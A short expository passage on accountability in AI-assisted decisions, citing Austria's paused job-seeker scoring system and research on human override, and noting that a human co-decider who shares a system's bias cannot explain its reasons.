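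Finally, someone may have to justify the decision. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) notes that regulations and ethical principles often require a person to remain accountable for consequential choices. Austria's employment agency planned a system to score job-seekers' chances of finding work, but put it on hold in 2021 over privacy objections. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) write in *Better Together?* that the agency's counsellors could have overridden a score but would have had to give a reason. In their study of the system, explanations helped groups of non-experts find arguments for and against using it.

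The tree does ensure that someone can defend each outcome, since at least one human always voted for it and presumably had reasons. That person can tell a rejected applicant why she would have refused him, but not why the system did or whether his postcode was the reason. If she shares the system's bias, their agreement settles the case before anyone else looks at his file.
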